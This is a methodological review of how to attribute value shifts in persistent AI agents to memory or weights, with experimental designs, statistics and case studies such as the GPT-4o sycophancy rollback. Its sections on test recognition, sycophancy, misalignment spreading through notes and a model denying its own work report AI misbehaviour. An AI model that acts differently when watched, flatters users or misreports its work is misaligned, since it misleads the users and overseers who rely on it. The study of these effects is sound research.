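A change of scale can reverse the sign of an interaction. VanderWeele and Knol give lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone and 4.50% for both. Adding the separate effects predicts a risk of 1.51% for people exposed to both, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale. But their odds of lung cancer were 0.80 times what multiplying the separate effects on the odds predicts, so the interaction is negative on that scale.

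VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two exposures both have an effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Reporting only that weights and memory interact is therefore not very informative. VanderWeele and Knol consider the additive scale more relevant to public health because it shows how many cases an intervention would prevent. For the same reason, percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many unsafe purchases a reset would avoid. Log-odds may be more useful for comparing agents whose rates are close to 0% or 100%, where there is little room for a further change in percentage points. If researchers publish all four rates, readers can calculate the interaction on either scale.

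### Why the design finds carriers and not origins

The crossed design shows which components now hold the shift, but not where it began, because different histories could produce the same W1 and M1 and therefore the same four rates. The change could have begun in memory. For example, the assistant, on its original weights, might have concluded from a few profitable orders that the company cared most about price and then bought cheaply for months, after which the company trained an adapter on the logs of those purchases. Alternatively, the change could have begun in the weights, if an early training run made the model more concerned with cost and the model then wrote notes about savings.

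Tallam describes a longer chain of this kind. A change in an agent's self-description alters what the agent notices, which alters what it stores in memory, which alters the data available for later training. Influence can also run the other way, because an agent with new weights may interpret the same self-description differently.

Some systems create this feedback deliberately. COVE, Ji and colleagues' system for dividing knowledge between memory and weights, uses memories to help the agent produce good examples, then trains the weights on those examples. Ji and colleagues warn that this training can implicitly store the memories' content in the weights. Memory also influences when training happens. For tasks it classifies as suitable for training, COVE updates the weights when performance stops improving, when it has collected enough good examples, or when the agent fails most of its first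 tasks.

Feedback may also explain part of an interaction. If the notes and the adapter both come from the same six months of purchases, the adapter may respond strongly to those notes and weakly to notes from another plant. Testing the later weights with another assistant's notes about savings would show whether the strong response is specific to the assistant's own notes.

### Crossing the writer of a memory with its reader

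An experimenter can isolate one part of the feedback by having two models write notes on the same history, then having each model read both sets. Goyal and Ray did this for factual recall. They scripted 48 histories and asked 160 questions about each, covering direct facts, changes over time, contradictions and facts that took several steps to connect. The answers were random codes, so the models could not know them from training.

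The two models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. Each wrote free-form notes, choosing what to keep, and filled in structured records with fixed fields such as a project's deadline. The table shows how many questions each reader answered correctly.

| Memory | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Notes by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Structured records by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
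| Structured records by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |

A company that replaced Llama with Qwen and kept Llama's notes would get 33.9% accuracy, compared with 47.2% if Qwen wrote its own. Llama's notes were poor for both models. Llama itself answered only 37.6% of the questions correctly from them, so Qwen's low accuracy is weak evidence that it had trouble understanding another model's notes. Using Qwen's notes instead improved accuracy by 9.9 points for Llama and 13.3 for Qwen. The interaction is the difference between these gains, 3.4 points, which suggests at most a small advantage from reading one's own notes.

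Further tests support this explanation. To find where accuracy was lost, Goyal and Ray gave the readers the exact notes that contained each answer, and then the original events. About 80% of the loss with free-form notes came from writing them, 6% from finding the right note and 14% from the reader. In an earlier calibration, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the required evidence and Llama's 64.5%. Rewriting the notes in the new reader's style did not help.

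With structured records, the choice of writer made almost no difference. This may not hold for other tasks, because the researchers designed the fields to match the events in the histories.

The same design could test whether changed weights spread a shift through the notes they write. The experimenter would give the purchasing assistant's old and new weights the same recorded sessions and ask each to write notes, N0 and N1. The effect of the new weights through writing alone would be

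Y(W0, N1) − Y(W0, N0),

since the old weights read both sets. The effect through reading alone would be Y(W1, N0) − Y(W0, N0). If notes by the new weights made the old model choose cheaper suppliers, the change could have entered memory through the weights.

This test requires the original sessions, because notes leave things out. When Goyal and Ray had a new model repair another model's notes without the original history, the repaired notes never reached 90% of the accuracy of notes the new model had written itself. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, but Llama never did, because it ran out of output space each time.

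The study compared recall in two small models from different companies, not between old and new weights of one agent. The histories were also fixed, so a model's notes could not influence what happened next. In a working agent, a note about savings can lead to a cheap purchase, which is then added to the agent's records.

### Parallel runs from one starting state

To study the whole loop, an experimenter can copy an agent at the start and let the copies work separately under different restrictions. For instance, four copies of the purchasing assistant from the worked example could each work for six months, and the experimenter could then test each copy with its final weights and memory.

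| Run | What can change | Cheaper offers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both free | Weights and memory | 70% |
| Weights frozen | Memory only | 25% |
| Memory disabled | Weights only | 15% |
| Neither free | Nothing | 10% |

These runs show what would have happened if the company had never trained the model, or had never let it keep notes. The crossed design can't show this, because its weights and memories come from an agent in which the two could already influence each other.

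Combining the designs gives some evidence about feedback between memory and weights. With the old weights, the agent took the cheaper offer in 30% of trials when given the memory from the unrestricted run, and in 25% when given the memory it had written in the run with frozen weights. The 5-point difference suggests that the changing weights had made the unrestricted agent's notes more focused on cost. Similarly, with the starting memory, the agent took the cheaper offer in 20% of trials using the weights from the unrestricted run, but in only 15% using the weights trained in the run without memory. The notes may therefore have shaped the data that trained the weights.

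Different experiences could also explain these gaps. Only an agent that buys from a cheap supplier receives that supplier's deliveries, complaints and later offers. The experimenter can give every copy the same initial orders, but the copies' situations will diverge as soon as they make different choices. Two unrestricted copies could also diverge by chance, so each condition needs several runs.

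Disabling memory may also lead the agent to make more mistakes, which then enter its training data. In COVE, disabling memory could change when training happens. If the agent started with some notes, making the store read-only is better than removing it, because the agent keeps its starting knowledge.

Freezing the weights can also affect memory. ENGRAM, a system by Yang and colleagues, trains an adapter and then withdraws records the adapter can replace. An ENGRAM agent with frozen weights would keep more records available for retrieval, so its memory would differ from the unrestricted agent's for reasons unrelated to its aims.

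The experimenter can test one link more directly by training two copies that have no memory, one on its own logs and one on the unrestricted agent's logs. If only the second copy starts to favour cheap suppliers, something in the unrestricted agent's logs produced the shift, perhaps the influence of the notes or a different set of orders.

The run that holds both weights and memory fixed is a control. A change in its choices beyond chance would mean that something else had changed, such as a tool or the test itself.

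### What researchers have crossed so far

No published study appears to have run the full crossed design on an agent's values. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) come closer than most in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, which tests whether a model can pick up a harmful aim from another model's notes. However, they crossed different models rather than the old and new weights of one agent.

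On two benchmarks, Yang and colleagues report task-performance scores that come close to covering all four combinations of old and new weights with old and new memory. ALFWorld measures success at simulated household tasks, and WebQuestions measures how closely answers to factual questions match the correct ones.

| Version of the agent | ALFWorld | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, no stored experience | 57.0% | 37.8% |
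| Original weights, stored experience | 82.1% | 50.6% |
| Trained weights, no retrieval of stored experience | 85.1% | 51.5% |
| Full ENGRAM system | 90.3% | 53.7% |

On ALFWorld, memory alone added 25.1 points and training alone added 28.1, but the full system gained only 33.3. The interaction was therefore −19.9 points. On WebQuestions, the interaction was −10.6 points and the total gain was 15.9.

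A negative interaction creates the opposite problem from the one in the worked example. Turning off retrieval in the full ALFWorld agent lowers performance by only 5.2 points, and restoring the original weights lowers it by 8.2. Memory and the updated weights together account for the whole 33.3-point gain, so they are partly redundant, like the two notes about savings earlier. A shift in values could likewise be hard to remove if either the notes or the adapter alone were nearly enough to sustain it.

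These scores only approximate a crossed design. The version with neither component was a separate baseline with its own prompting method. The full system chose between weights and retrieval for each skill, so the combination varied across tasks. Yang and colleagues also trained the adapter on examples that included stored experience, so memory had already influenced the trained weights before they turned retrieval off.

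Tallam's reset experiment crossed memory with the self-description and kept the weights fixed. The second model scored each answer on the decisive manner described earlier, how strongly it favoured immediate action, and how thorough it was.

| Measure | Neither changed | Memory only | Self-description only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive manner | 2.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 | −3.4 |
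| Immediate action | 3.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 | −1.8 |
| Thoroughness | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | +2.4 |

On all three measures, the two changes together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Because thoroughness fell, its interaction is positive.

The limits of the scale could explain much of the overlap on the measures that rose. Adding the separate effects predicts 10.4 for decisive manner and 8.2 for immediate action, but the highest possible score was 7. The scale's limits don't explain the result for thoroughness, where the predicted score of 1.4 was above the minimum of 1. Memory and self-description therefore seem to have been partly interchangeable in their effect on thoroughness, at least on these five tasks.

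## Noise, faulty controls and effects of the test itself

Every design described so far subtracts one measured rate from another. Two tests of the same purchasing assistant, with the same weights and notes, would probably still give different rates. The experimenter needs to know how large that difference usually is before attributing a shift to memory or weights. An apparent shift can also come from a control that differs in more ways than intended, or from the agent's reaction to being tested.

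### Why identical agents diverge

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an agent, a single different token can have lasting effects. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a loop in which the model's output becomes an action, the action produces an observation, and the observation changes the state from which the model produces its next output. If one copy of the purchasing assistant searches for "cheap gloves" and another for "safety gloves", they may see different suppliers, buy different goods and write different notes, so that their memories no longer match by the evening.

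Turning off random sampling does not remove all the variation, because computers round numbers as they add them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, where the last binary digits of the result depend on the order of addition. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of this variation is that servers process requests in batches of changing size, and the batch size affects how the hardware groups its sums. On a shared server, the order of addition can therefore depend on other customers' requests. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks.

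Thinking Machines Lab has published routines that give the same result at any batch size. With them, the model Qwen3-8B produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the routines reduce the server's throughput by about 61.5%.

Timing adds further variation, since a message that arrives just after a decision cannot influence it. The ten simulated worlds of Alisch and colleagues began identically and diverged only because of sampling and its effect on the timing of the agents' turns.

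An exact replay would need the same weights, sampling settings, random-number state and numerical routines. It would also need the exact context of every model call, including the retrieved records and the list of tools, and recorded responses from every website, database, clock and person the agent dealt with. Fixing the random seed meets only one of these requirements. A company that rents its model usually can't control the serving conditions, so it has to measure the variation rather than eliminate it. Even a perfect replay would show only one of the ways the six months could have gone.

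### Measuring the spread

The experimenter measures the variation by running several copies from one saved state under the same conditions. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and grouped the final texts by similar content. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time. When Kaplanski inserted text meant to redirect the loop, up to about 67% of runs ended in a different group from their undisturbed counterpart. Only about 32 percentage points of that can be attributed to the inserted text, since undisturbed runs already differed about 35% of the time.

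Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested whether a coding agent did better when the software reminded it of its last finding. In a first set of 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without. When the same tasks were run again without the reminder, nine outcomes changed and the total rose from 25 to 28, so most of the apparent benefit could have been chance. On 50 new tasks, the agent solved 18 with the reminder and 23 without. Across all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without. Renor calculates that comparing 48 pairs of runs can reliably detect only effects of about 18 percentage points or more.

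For the purchasing assistant, a rate of 20% measured on 100 independent orders has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 4 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 5.7 points. A 45-point shift is far larger than that error. The 6-point effect of the model upgrade in the earlier checkpoint example is about the same size as that error, so the experimenter would need more runs to confirm it. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. With the typical spread in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

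Repeating the test from the assistant's final state measures only the noise in the test. To learn how much results could vary from one six-month run to another, the experimenter has to start several copies from the original state and let each build its own history. Suppose five copies with frozen weights took 18, 24, 31, 35 and 42 cheap offers. A single copy with retrained weights that took 40 would then be little evidence that training mattered, even if the experimenter had measured the 40 precisely.

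The server can also differ between tests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. Testing the old and new agents alternately on the same server avoids mistaking this variation for a change in values.

### Observations that are not independent

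The standard error above is too small if the orders influence one another. When an agent writes to memory as it works, one misleading note can spoil several later tasks. For this reason, *AdMem* (2026), which compares agents with and without a memory that grows from task to task, treats such tasks as a cluster. It describes the right experiment as repeated runs with the tasks in different orders.

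The intraclass correlation ρ measures how strong the clustering is. It is the share of the total variation that lies between runs, as opposed to between tasks within a run. With m tasks in each run, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose an experimenter carries out three runs of 10 tasks each, and ρ is 0.17. Then D = 1 + 9 × 0.17 = 2.53, and the 30 observations carry as much information as 30 / 2.53, or about 12, independent ones. The true standard error is √2.53 = 1.59 times the one calculated as if all 30 were independent.

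Each task added to a run contributes less information than the one before. However many tasks a run includes, it can't provide more information than 1/ρ independent observations, which is 5.9 here. Three runs can therefore provide the equivalent of at most about 18 independent observations, while 30 runs with one task each would provide 30.

Repeated answers to the same question form clusters too. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in memory that an agent writes for itself, used 360 runs on 36 facts and found a correlation of 0.077 between runs on the same fact. With the resulting design effect of 1.69, the 360 runs gave about as much information as 213 independent runs. Clustering was much stronger in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values with 225 short scenarios. Each model answered every scenario 30 times with almost no variation, so treating all 6,750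 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

### When the test finds no difference

A small or noisy experiment will often miss a real effect. As Luo and colleagues write, "Nonsignificance alone is not equivalence." If restoring the assistant's old weights makes no statistically significant difference to its choices, the weights may still have played a part, so an engineer can't conclude from this result that memory caused the shift.

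An equivalence test addresses this. The experimenter chooses in advance a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The two agents count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The table shows four invented results for the purchasing assistant with a margin of 5 points.

| Difference in cheap purchases | 90% interval | Significant difference | Equivalent within 5 points |
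|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −6 to +14 | No | No |
| +1 | −2 to +4 | No | Yes |
| +2 | +1 to +3 | Yes | Yes |
| +12 | +6 to +18 | Yes | No |

Only the second and third results would justify treating the weights as unimportant. The first means the experiment is too small to tell whether they matter. The third can occur because a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In Alisch and colleagues' swaps, for example, memory had a slight advantage over self-description that was statistically significant but within a margin of 0.075 on their scale.

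An interaction between weights and memory is harder to rule out than a difference between two measured rates, because its estimate combines four rates and has about twice the variance. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about twice as many runs in each combination of weights and memory as detecting a difference of the same size.

A finding of equivalence also applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful, and then asked whether it would seek resources or autonomy beyond what its task needed. After training in which 75% of the answers were harmful, the model gave acceptable answers 1.2 points less often than after training on correct advice alone, and the 90% interval lay within 3 points of zero. The model reasoned before answering in that test, and with reasoning switched off, the same weights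 scored 30.4 points lower. A company that tested a new adapter only with reasoning on could wrongly attribute a change in values to the notes rather than the weights.

In a separate experiment with the same training, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the measured shift from 21 points to 5. An experimenter should therefore test every combination of weights and memory both with and without reasoning.

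### Four ways a memory comparison went wrong

Son, Han and colleagues (2026) report faults in their own experiments in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*. Their system answers questions by dividing the evidence among several agents. Its persistent memory saves the reasoning from each question and retrieves similar reasoning for later ones. To measure the memory's benefit, they ran ablations, which are experiments that disable one component and compare the results. The early ablations seemed to show that memory helped.

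The first fault was that nothing read the saved reasoning. Both conditions in every earlier comparison had run without memory, so any difference between them had another cause. Son and colleagues recommend counting how often each component runs and requiring the count to be above zero. An experimenter can also plant a recognisable item and check that it reaches the model. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), the model reading the memory recovered a planted code in all 22 tests that included one and reported no code in the 17 tests that didn't. Even a working mechanism may deliver little. On one set of hardware, Renor's software had something to insert at only 47% of the points where it was supposed to remind the agent, and on another set, 65%.

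The second fault was that repeated runs were not independent, because memory carried over between them. An agent given the same questions again could retrieve its own earlier conclusions. In one run, all 100 questions already had a saved record. On one dataset, scores rose with every repetition in all six groups of runs, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 10,000. Clearing the saved reasoning between runs lowered one score from 0.295 to 0.228. Searching the memory with the test questions beforehand would have revealed the problem.

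The conditions with and without memory differed in more than memory. The switch that disabled memory also moved the program from a server to a local process, changed where it found its evidence, and changed its supporting software. On a multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro, the condition with memory appeared to score 37 points higher. Nearly all of the gain came from a correction to the parser, the step that extracts the chosen letter from the model's answer, which the researchers had made in only one condition. With the same parser in both, the gain was one point.

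A test of the purchasing assistant could easily have the same fault. If the assistant has learned from its notes to end each reply with a supplier's name, a parser that looks for the name there will read its choices correctly. After a reset, the assistant may phrase its replies differently, and the parser could miss some of its choices. To prevent hidden differences, Son and colleagues advise comparing the actual requests sent to the model, which should differ only in the field under study.

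Comparing the requests sent in each condition cannot reveal effects of when the conditions ran. The condition with memory always ran first, and the one without it failed more often. In one dataset, 17 questions failed without memory and one failed with it, because a component went offline near the end of the second run. Counting failures as wrong answers produced an apparent memory gain of 7.1 points. Excluding every question that failed in either condition changed that gain to a loss of 0.6 points. Alternating the order of the conditions would spread such outages more evenly between them.

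The fourth fault was that the effects the researchers had been ready to report were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 9 to 10 points either way. Much of this variation seems to have come from the leftover memory, since the range shrank to about 1 point once they cleared it between runs.

After these corrections, memory raised accuracy by 1.5 points across eight datasets, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +4.6. This is weak evidence about persistent agents because the questions were unrelated to one another, and in the six datasets the researchers checked, the memory had anything to retrieve for only 24% of questions. Clearing the memory between conditions also removed most of what it could have contributed. With a persistent agent, the experimenter can avoid this by restoring the same copy of its six-month memory before every run.

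### Matching the text and fixing the judge

The length of the added text can matter as well as its content, as with the altered records described earlier. In Renor's experiment, the memory section and its tools added about 2,000 tokens to every request. On one set of hardware, the software compressed the conversation 45 times with memory and 23 times without, so the agent with memory may also have lost more of its recent work.

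A filler of the same length controls for this, but its content matters. When Kaplan replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, most of the model's answers were about the trip. Meaningless filler avoids that problem but may be too easy to ignore. In Kaplanski's loops, repeating one passage moved 54% to 58% of runs lastingly out of their original group, while varied passages of the same total length moved 74% to 79%.

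The neutral notes about deliveries or packaging suggested earlier are still the best filler for the purchasing assistant. They should match the original notes in length, number of records, format and position in the context. Suppose the assistant takes 24 cheap offers with no notes, 31 with filler and 63 with its own notes. Of the 39 additional purchases, 7 are then due to the presence of text and 32 to the content of the notes. Using two or three different fillers would show whether the result of 31 depends on the choice of filler.

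If a language model scores the answers, the same version should score all of them. *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers* (2026) regenerated every answer under one procedure and sealed the answers before a fixed judge graded them. A fixed judge's errors tend to cancel when it scores an agent before and after a change. They will not cancel if the judge can see which condition an answer came from, or if it scores the agent's new kind of behaviour inaccurately.

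Asking the judge to rate the same item again adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. In Kaplan's tests, the judge contributed 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models. More test questions would therefore have improved precision more than a better judge. Neither change would have helped Tallam's pilot, because it lacked a repeated baseline.

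### Testing on saved copies

A persistent agent may remember its test, so measuring the agent could change it. If the purchasing assistant answers 100 questions about price and safety, it could write a note that the company seems worried about its choice of suppliers, and buy differently the next day.

Running the tests on saved copies, as in the memory swaps, avoids this. Each test order should go to a separate copy with its own memory store and simulated suppliers. If a test copy is still connected to the original store, its notes will reach the working assistant. The experimenter deletes each copy afterwards.

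Separate copies also keep the questions from influencing one another. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), researchers gave each of several simulated characters a series of scenarios in one conversation. A character designed to be sceptical said it was going through a "lightning round" of scenarios, and later speculated that the questions were checking its consistency. The characters showed stronger signs of recognising the test as the conversation went on.

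### Agents that recognise the test

Testing copies of an agent does not prevent them from recognising the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how a model that recognises a test can produce misleading results, either by behaving well because someone is checking or by behaving badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that the results would not be reliable.

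A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks can miss cases of recognition. The strongest evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from experiments that manipulate it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. However, Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

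Recognition of the test largely cancels out of a comparison only if it is equally common in every condition and has the same effect in each, and it is often more common in some conditions than others. Kaplan's models mentioned being tested in 11% to 15% of their answers after medical training, but in 75% when the untrained model instead had 100 harmful medical exchanges in its context. Those exchanges did not shift its answers about resources and autonomy, while training on harmful advice alone shifted them by 12 points. An experimenter could conclude that this material affects behaviour through the weights and not through context, but the model may have answered carefully because the odd history revealed the test. Training also used far more material, with 6,000 examples against 100 exchanges. Kaplan found no relation between how much a question looked like a test and how far training shifted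 the answers to it, which makes recognition a less likely explanation for the training result but is little evidence about the context result.

Each design has its own version of this problem. In a checkpoint comparison, the newer model may be better at spotting tests and so appear safer than it is at work. After a reset, an agent whose self-description mentions months of experience may notice that its memory is empty. Replays and memory swaps give an agent a past that it did not produce. Wang and colleagues (see the section on replay) asked Claude Opus 4.5 about transcripts in which its supposed earlier turns described serious misconduct. They report that it disowned those turns in 88% of cases, although they had no genuine transcripts of that kind for comparison. In their simpler tests, a mismatch in style mainly affected whether models identified text as not their own, while a mismatch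 in preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

In a crossed design, the measured results can show a false interaction if the assistant recognizes that its memory and weights do not match. Suppose the assistant would take the cheaper offer in 10% of orders with old weights and old memory, 30% with new memory alone, 20% with new weights alone and 40% with both. The effects add up, so the interaction is zero. Now suppose that in the two mixed combinations, the assistant notices that its memory does not fit its usual way of writing and becomes more careful, which lowers each rate by 10 points. The experimenter measures 10%, 20%, 10% and 40%, and calculates an interaction of 40 − 20 − 10 + 10 = 20 points.

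Asking the agent whether it noticed an experimenter's changes to its history is only a partial check. Claude Opus 4.6 denied having done most of its own successful work on one set of coding tasks, so its answer would be weak evidence either way. If the experimenter does ask, they should ask a separate copy, after it has made its decision.

A sham swap, in which the experimenter exports an agent's own memory and reloads it through the same process as a real swap, gives better evidence. If the agent's choices change, that would point to the loading process as the cause. If they don't, the experimenter can load the memory of a similar agent that has not shifted, a control missing from the battery tests of Alisch and colleagues. The experimenter can then compare the real swap with this control instead of with the untouched agent.

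## What can be attributed in deployed systems

The experiments described so far assume that one experimenter can save, restore and recombine every part of an agent. In a commercial product, several parties control those parts. The developer trains and usually hosts the model. The operator builds an agent on it, as the manufacturer did with its purchasing assistant. An outside evaluator, such as an academic or a regulator, often has no more access than an ordinary customer.

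### What each party can hold fixed

| Part | Developer | Operator | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can run any version it has archived | Can request a dated version while the developer still offers it | Can request a version by name, or download it if the weights are public |
| Hidden prompts and filters | Can fix them | Can fix its own instructions but not the developer's | Can fix neither in a finished product |
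| Retrieval | Can fix it in its own products | Can fix it if it runs the search itself | Can bypass it by putting text directly into the context |
| Stored memory | Can copy it, within its privacy rules | Can copy and edit its own agents' stores | Can use what the product exports or users donate |
| User history | Can replay it, within the same rules | Can replay its own logs | Can use donated or invented conversations |

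A developer that kept the old versions can run every contrast in the earlier sections, including the crossed design. An operator can run resets, replays, memory swaps and edits to records at any time, but it can compare old and new weights only while the developer serves both. After the old model is retired, the operator can't find out how that model would have acted on the assistant's later notes, so it needs to run the crossed design before then.

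An outside evaluator can open a new account as a fresh-instance control and compare it with an experienced one. The evaluator can also run replays and swaps through the programming interface (API), using histories that users donate. However, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that commercial chatbots' memory features are not available through the API. The evaluator therefore has to build an imitation of the product's memory and hope that it behaves similarly.

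Even a dated model name may not identify a fixed configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list what a developer can change under one name: weights, system prompts, retrieval, misuse filters, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. They also examined the system fingerprint, a label that OpenAI returns with its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. After 69,600 observations of six model names over two months, they concluded that no name, dated or undated, reliably identified one configuration. A customer who sees a new fingerprint learns only that something may have changed, not necessarily the weights.

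### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company said the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was not meeting its expectations. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

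OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

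The company said it had seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that the effect was broad. It published no figures for either statement.

The rollback resembles restoring the old weights while leaving users' memories in place, since neither account mentions clearing them. If the excess flattery then disappeared, the update was responsible for it. This is reasonable evidence that accumulated memories alone had not caused the problem. But the prompt had changed a day earlier, so two interventions overlapped, and OpenAI released no sycophancy scores from before, during or after the episode.

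The rollback also could not show whether the update and users' memories had reinforced each other. Restoring the old weights while keeping the later memory removes the weight effect and the interaction together, which is w + i in the notation of the crossed design. The update was meant, among other things, to improve how the model handled memory, so the new model may have responded more strongly to the same stored profile. The rollback also did not identify which training change mattered, because it reversed them all at once.

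OpenAI could have learned more before the release, when it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Switching memory off for a random half of each group would have let it compare all four combinations of old and new model, with and without memory. It would also have needed a better measure of sycophancy, because it had no release test for it and its comparison of users did not track it in enough detail. The users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off.

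### Do user profiles and histories raise sycophancy?

Jain and colleagues tested this with real histories. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, sending it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

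Each model answered under four conditions: with no context, with unrelated synthetic conversations as long as a student's history, with the student's real conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from those real conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations | Memory profile |
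|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

Claude Sonnet 4 started at 36% and rose by 2 points with real conversations and by 33 points with a profile. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

For GPT 4.1 Mini, strangers' synthetic conversations had about as much effect as the student's own, so that effect did not depend on knowing anything about the user. The large effect of profiles is harder to interpret because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the other conditions lacked. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Giving the model the same instruction with another student's profile would separate the effect of the instruction from that of the information.

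Content did matter in the second experiment, where students rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Adding a student's history made no significant difference on average. But the better a model could infer the student's politics from the history, the closer the match. Each step on a five-step accuracy scale raised the rating by 0.20 points out of 4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

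Commercial memory systems give the model short records extracted from past conversations, and these can raise sycophancy more than the conversations themselves. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception, then asked a model a question on which that misconception would mislead it. They counted how often the model gave up an answer it had got right without any history and switched to the user's wrong one. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

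| What the model read first | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Records from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Records from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Records from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The first row presumably reflects ordinary variation between runs. Mem0's records averaged only 47 tokens per moral conversation, yet they had about seven times the effect of the full text, probably because extraction keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's objection. When the simulated assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, the rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0, but from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep. When the user also accepted the criticism, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%.

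An operator who replayed the full conversations to find the cause of a shift could therefore miss most of the effect, because the agent had been reading its memory records instead. The prompt that presents those records also matters. In a separate comparison on moral questions, memory content raised sycophancy to 1.55 times the rate with chat history, and memory-style prompts raised it to 1.31 times.

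The models seem to have deferred to whatever the records contained, so these switches may not mean that they had come to value agreement over truth. When the stored belief was correct, models that had first answered a moral question wrongly switched to the right answer in 72% to 87% of cases. The two studies make OpenAI's remark about memory plausible, but neither tested the April 2025 update with ChatGPT's own memory, so they don't show how much memory contributed to that episode.

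### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

An operator may suspect that the developer has changed a model without changing its name. The usual test is to send the model the same prompts on two dates, without the agent's memory, and compare how often each answer occurs, since a single answer can differ by chance.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a method of this kind to check companies that resell access to other companies' models. It uses five simple prompts that ask the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each from a trusted source, then 50 from the service under suspicion. For each prompt, a chi-squared statistic compares the observed counts n with the counts μ expected if both sources had the same distribution:

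χ² = Σ (n − μ)² / μ.

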